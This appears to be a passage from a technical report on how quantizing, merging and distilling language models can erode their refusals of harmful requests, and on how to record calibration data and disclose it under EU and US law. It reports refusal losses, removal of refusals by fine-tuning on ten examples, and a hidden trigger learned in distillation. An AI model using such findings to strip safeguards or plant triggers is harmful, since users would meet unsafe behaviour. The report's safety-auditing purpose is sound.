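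The way the software groups prompts can also change the answers. Abbas and colleagues ran SmolLM2 1.7B in an 8-bit format that rounds activations as well as weights, then shuffled the 520 prompts. This changed the refusal label for 35 answers, compared with 1 at full precision. They recommend processing one prompt at a time, or at least keeping the groups identical for every version.

### Isolating the calibration text

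Results for Llama 3.2 1B show why it is risky to infer a cause from separate studies. AWQ and GPTQ lowered the model's refusal rate by more than 60 points in Kadadekar's audit, while NF4 changed it by only 0.4 points in the study by Abbas and colleagues. Calibration text is an obvious possible cause, because AWQ and GPTQ use it and NF4 does not, but the studies also differed in their quantization methods, software and detectors, any of which could account for the gap.

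To isolate the effect of the calibration text, an engineer should change only that text and keep the quantization method, the number of bits, the tool's random seed, the number of calibration tokens and the whole safety test the same. The engineer should also draw several samples from each source. The comparison proposed earlier, between web pages, ordinary chats and chats with refusals, fits this design. Comparing web pages with ordinary chats shows the effect of chat text, and comparing ordinary chats with chats that contain refusals shows the effect of adding refusals.

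Suppose five samples of ordinary chats produce models that refuse 90%, 91%, 92%, 93% and 94% of harmful prompts, and five samples with refusals produce 92%, 93%, 94%, 95% and 96%. The averages differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point and a p-value of about 0.08. This weakly suggests that refusals help, and more samples could settle it. With only one sample from each source, the engineer could have found anything from a 2-point loss to a 6-point gain.

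In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) used this design to study accuracy. They compared general text with a mixture that included exam-style questions, and repeated each comparison with four seeds on six models. They averaged each model's results across seeds before comparing models, so that four runs of one model did not count as four independent models. At 4 bits, the average effect was less than 0.1 points for all five methods. At 2 bits, the mixture raised accuracy by 1.83 points with SignRound V2, a method that adjusts its rounding over many steps.

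There is much less evidence about safety. Chhabra and Khalili's pruning comparison changed only the text, but it used only one calibration set of each kind. For quantization, *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) replaced C4 with 1,000 worked mathematics solutions as the calibration text for GPTQ and AWQ, and reports that its conclusions about safety stayed the same. This is some evidence that the topic of the text matters little. But neither source was chosen to contain refusals, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding them would help.

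It also makes sense to test a version made without calibration text, such as NF4 or plain rounding at the same number of bits. If that version loses as many refusals as the others, better calibration text may not solve the problem, and the engineer should try another format or more bits first. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests, so 8 bits is a sensible fallback when the device has enough memory.

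## Recording and reviewing the data

An engineer who compressed a model can change the calibration text and rerun the comparison, but outsiders can do that only if they know which text the engineer used. Likewise, they can't trace a merged model's behaviour without its coefficients, or a student model's without knowing its teacher. Publishers share some of this information, often because a tool records it, but the law seldom requires it.

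### What model pages disclose

Many openly downloadable models are on Hugging Face, a website where each has a page called a model card. A few cards give an idea of how much the details vary, though they can't show what most publishers do.

The card for *gemma-3-4b-it-quantized.w4a16*, a 4-bit version of a Google model, includes the code used to make the 4-bit model. The code takes the first 512 examples from the neuralmagic/calibration dataset, using at most 2,048 tokens from each. Anyone can look up that text as long as the dataset stays the same. But owners can edit a dataset without renaming it, so a precise reference also needs a revision identifier, which points to one saved version.

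The card for *phi-4 — W4A16 (compressed-tensors)*, from the small publisher atlas, has a reproducibility table that lists the source model, the tool and its version, the GPTQ settings and the calibration dataset, ultrachat-200k. To repeat the work, a reader would also need to know how many of the dataset's roughly 200,000 conversations the tool used and how it picked them. The card for Red Hat AI's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-W4A16* specifies which parts of the model stayed at their original precision, which is also needed to repeat the work.

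Test results on model cards can leave out safety. The card for Red Hat AI's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-quantized.w4a16* lists general leaderboard tasks and reasoning tests, none of which measures refusals. Cards can also change long after release. Red Hat AI updated its card for *phi-4-quantized.w4a16* about six months after uploading the model's configuration, so a record should include a date.

Merge cards range from complete to nearly empty. mergekit-community's upload *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* includes the full configuration file, which is only 433 bytes. One saved version of the card for *Marcoro14-7B-slerp* names both source models but has a placeholder where the configuration should be. In *MergeKit YAML Config*, mrfakename asked a model's author for the missing file. The author no longer had it and posted a similar one, which listed Mistral 7B twice, although the actual model combined two different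 fine-tuned models.

The dataset used to distill a model is often unavailable. DeepSeek named R1 as the teacher of its small reasoning models and gave the approximate number of examples. It did not release the examples with the models, so outsiders couldn't count the refusals among them.

### What the tools record

Red Hat (2025) makes preparing calibration data a separate step in its quick-start guide to LLM Compressor, a quantization library. In the script on the Qwen3 model card, the publisher passes a dataset to the library and then saves the model and its tokenizer. The save commands don't save the calibration text, so the publisher has to record it separately.

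The llama.cpp software can use an importance matrix, or imatrix, which stores the mean square of each input on a calibration text. These values correspond to the diagonal of GPTQ's table. Whoever builds the matrix must supply the text file, and the llama.cpp documentation gives a WikiText file as an example. The matrix is optional for formats such as Q4_K_M, so readers can't tell from the format's name whether calibration text affected the rounding.

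llama.cpp (2024) began storing the matrix's file name and the number of text chunks in the quantized model's metadata. This shows that someone used a matrix and roughly how much text went into it, but a file name is weak evidence of what the text contained. Qwen's guide, for example, recommends text that represents the intended field and names the file "calibration-text.txt", so two people could follow it with completely different texts and leave the same names in their metadata.

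The tool also warns when a matrix contains only partial data, which can happen if some experts in a mixture-of-experts model receive no tokens from the text (llama.cpp, 2025). The person building the matrix sees this warning, but someone who downloads the finished model may not.

Merging software produces better records. The mergekit toolkit reads a configuration file that lists the source models, the method and the coefficients, and it writes a basic model card. In mixture-of-experts mode, the configuration file also includes the example prompts that describe what each expert is good at.

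A merge configuration lists the final coefficients but not the validation set used to select them, even though the choice of that set can determine whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such a record. Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train them, even if the models are free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

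The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recent reform, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the duties for general-purpose models as already in force. So far the Commission's AI Office has mainly held compliance talks with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

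Whether a compressed or merged model needs a summary depends on who made it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention distillation, quantization and merging as ways a developer may continue working on its own model. The Commission treats the result as the same model, so the original developer's duties continue.

A different company takes on those duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the change used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The guidelines give the example of a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so another company would have to train that model on more than 12 trillion tokens to pass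 that threshold. The largest recovery run by Xin and colleagues used 6 billion tokens, or one two-thousandth of that amount.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold. For an ordinary model with 8 billion weights, that threshold is about 700 billion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most modifications will fall below the limit. The test is a poor guide to changes in safety, because Qi and colleagues removed many of a model's refusals with ten examples.

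Merges are harder to classify because the guidelines don't settle which computation counts towards the one-third test. Under the guidelines, the computation used to produce the weights being combined counts towards a merged model's cumulative total, which helps determine whether the model poses a systemic risk. If the same rule applied to the one-third test, adding a second complete model could easily exceed the limit, but if only the merging calculation counts, hardly any merge would come close. The guidelines are also not legally binding.

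When a company does owe a summary, this is how far it reaches:

| Data or setting | What the EU summary requires |
|---|---|
| Calibration text | Unclear, because the template doesn't mention it |
| Recovery training data | Covered as training data, often only in general terms |
| Merge recipe | The names of source models already on the market, but no coefficients |
| Data for choosing a merge | No specific item |
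| Teacher in distillation | Its name if it is on the market, otherwise information about it |
| Distillation prompts | No specific item beyond the general data categories |
| Filters | Measures against illegal content, but not selection to improve capability |

Calibration text is a borderline case for the summary, which must cover data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. GPTQ doesn't train the model on its calibration text, which suggests the summary can leave it out. But Red Hat describes calibration data as "used to train the quantization parameters", and the case for including the text is stronger when a tool learns its rounding from it.

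Even if calibration text counts as training content, the summary probably wouldn't identify it. Companies have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type in the training set. With 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff would be 300 billion tokens, over a million times the size of the usual calibration set. Companies could describe smaller datasets in general terms.

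The rule on filters leaves a larger gap, because a developer who deletes refusals from distillation data to improve capability would not have to report the deletion.

Companies must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, including information about training, testing and validation data. Prompts used to choose between merges could reasonably count as validation data. But the public wouldn't see this documentation, and free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

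California and New York regulate only the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For a model with 8 billion weights, reaching that threshold would take about 2,000 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times the amount in the EU example. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a developer must publish a report before releasing a frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. The report must include the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments. The report does not have to cover training data, calibration text or merge settings.

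Large developers describe in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so a 4-bit version of a frontier model might need a new report at one company but not at another. SB 53's introductory digest describes a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, but it doesn't specify whether calibration text counts as training data.

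New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives it almost the same reporting requirements. The original version would also have covered models made by distilling a frontier model, but a 2026 amendment removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, so state officials could still add details.

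### A short record for a compressed model

A useful record would fit on a model card. This one is for Fennel 8B Chat W4, an invented 4-bit model, and all its figures are invented too:

| Field | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | Fennel 8B Chat, revision 4c81e0 | Which model is the right comparison? |
| Method | GPTQ, 4 bits, groups of 128, output layer at 16 bits; LLM Compressor 0.12.0 | How can someone repeat the compression? |
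| Role of the data | Measurement only; no recovery training | Does the data need the same review as fine-tuning data? |
| Calibration sources | By tokens: 80% ordinary chats, 10% refusals, 10% harmless requests that sound alarming; list of datasets and revisions attached | Did the text cover the behaviour of interest? |
| Size and sampling | 256 samples of 2,048 tokens; random seed 17 | How can someone draw the same sample, or a different one? |
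| Format and languages | The model's chat template and the product's system prompt; 80% English, 20% Spanish | Does the text resemble real use? |
| Replies | Written by the source model | Where did the refusals come from? |
| Filters | Removed 38 dialogues in which the source model complied with a harmful request | What did the publisher take out? |
| Selection | Compared 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% refusals on 600 prompts kept out of the final test | Did the publisher choose the recipe using the final test? |
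| Refusals | 93.8% of 1,000 harmful prompts before, 93.1% after; 90% interval for the change: −1.9 to +0.5 points | Does the model still refuse harmful requests? |
| Over-refusals | 8.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts before, 8.6% after; 90% interval: −0.6 to +1.6 points | Does it refuse too much? |
| Known gaps | Jailbreak tests in English only | What still needs testing? |
| Fingerprints | SHA-256 hashes of the calibration file and the released weights | Are these the same files that the publisher used and tested? |

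A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file almost certainly changes the code, so the hash identifies the file without revealing its contents.

Other steps need a few more fields:

- A merge record should include the exact version of every source model, the configuration file, the number of recipes tried and the prompts that decided between them.
- For recovery training, the important details are the training target, the number of tokens and the source of the answers.
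- A distillation record should identify the teacher's exact version and system prompt, the base models of both teacher and student, and the number of refusals before and after each filter.

### Arguments about full disclosure

Full disclosure would mean publishing the datasets along with the record. The best reason to publish them is that outsiders could then find out why a model changed. With the original texts and settings, for example, another researcher could rebuild the files in Kadadekar's audit and check whether the calibration text caused their losses. Outsiders could also check whether a publisher chose a merge using the same prompts that later appeared in its safety results.

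Keeping these records should add little work, even for volunteers who publish many compressed models. The usual calibration set is only about a megabyte of text, far smaller than the model itself, and tools could fill in most of the record automatically. Poor record-keeping also creates work. *MIX-STQ quantization research artifacts* describes an importance matrix that its makers lost and had to recompute twice, which took about five minutes on a large graphics card each time. Recomputing a matrix is harder for larger models. According to *Add imatrix computing tips*, 512 gigabytes of memory is just enough to compute one for a model with 405 billion weights.

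Publishing distillation data can take much more work. The dataset might be large and contain private conversations or licensed text, so someone would have to review it first. In that case, it makes sense to publish the record without the examples.

The need to protect trade secrets is a stronger objection. A company may spend a lot of money building a good set of distillation prompts, and a competitor could copy it in minutes. The Commission accepted similar concerns when it wrote the EU template, which is partly why companies don't have to reveal exactly how they mix and select their data. This objection is much weaker for a calibration set of 512 examples from a public dataset.

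Companies can also protect a secret without withholding the whole record. They could keep the prompts private but name the teacher model, report how many refusals each filter removed and publish a hash of the dataset. If a problem appeared later, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that the company had handed over the original file. California and New York already allow something similar for safety reports, where developers may remove trade secrets but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The same arrangement would suit datasets that a publisher has good reason not to release because they contain harmful answers.

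If the finished model passes its safety tests, recording and reviewing the calibration text is largely unnecessary. Nobody can read 128 samples and reliably predict how a model's refusals will change, but a test can measure the change directly.

But a test covers only the behaviour someone thought to include, so it could easily miss a hidden trigger such as the female names in the French experiment. A record can suggest what else to test, such as a language missing from the data or a trait of a teacher that shares the student's base model. Such a record is especially useful for distillation, because reading the examples may not reveal what the student learned from them.

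Keeping a record can't replace testing, because a model with a complete and accurate record may still be one that no longer refuses harmful requests. If a publisher has time for only one, testing should come first. But it takes only a few minutes to save the calibration file and note the source model, the tool's version and the dataset's revision.
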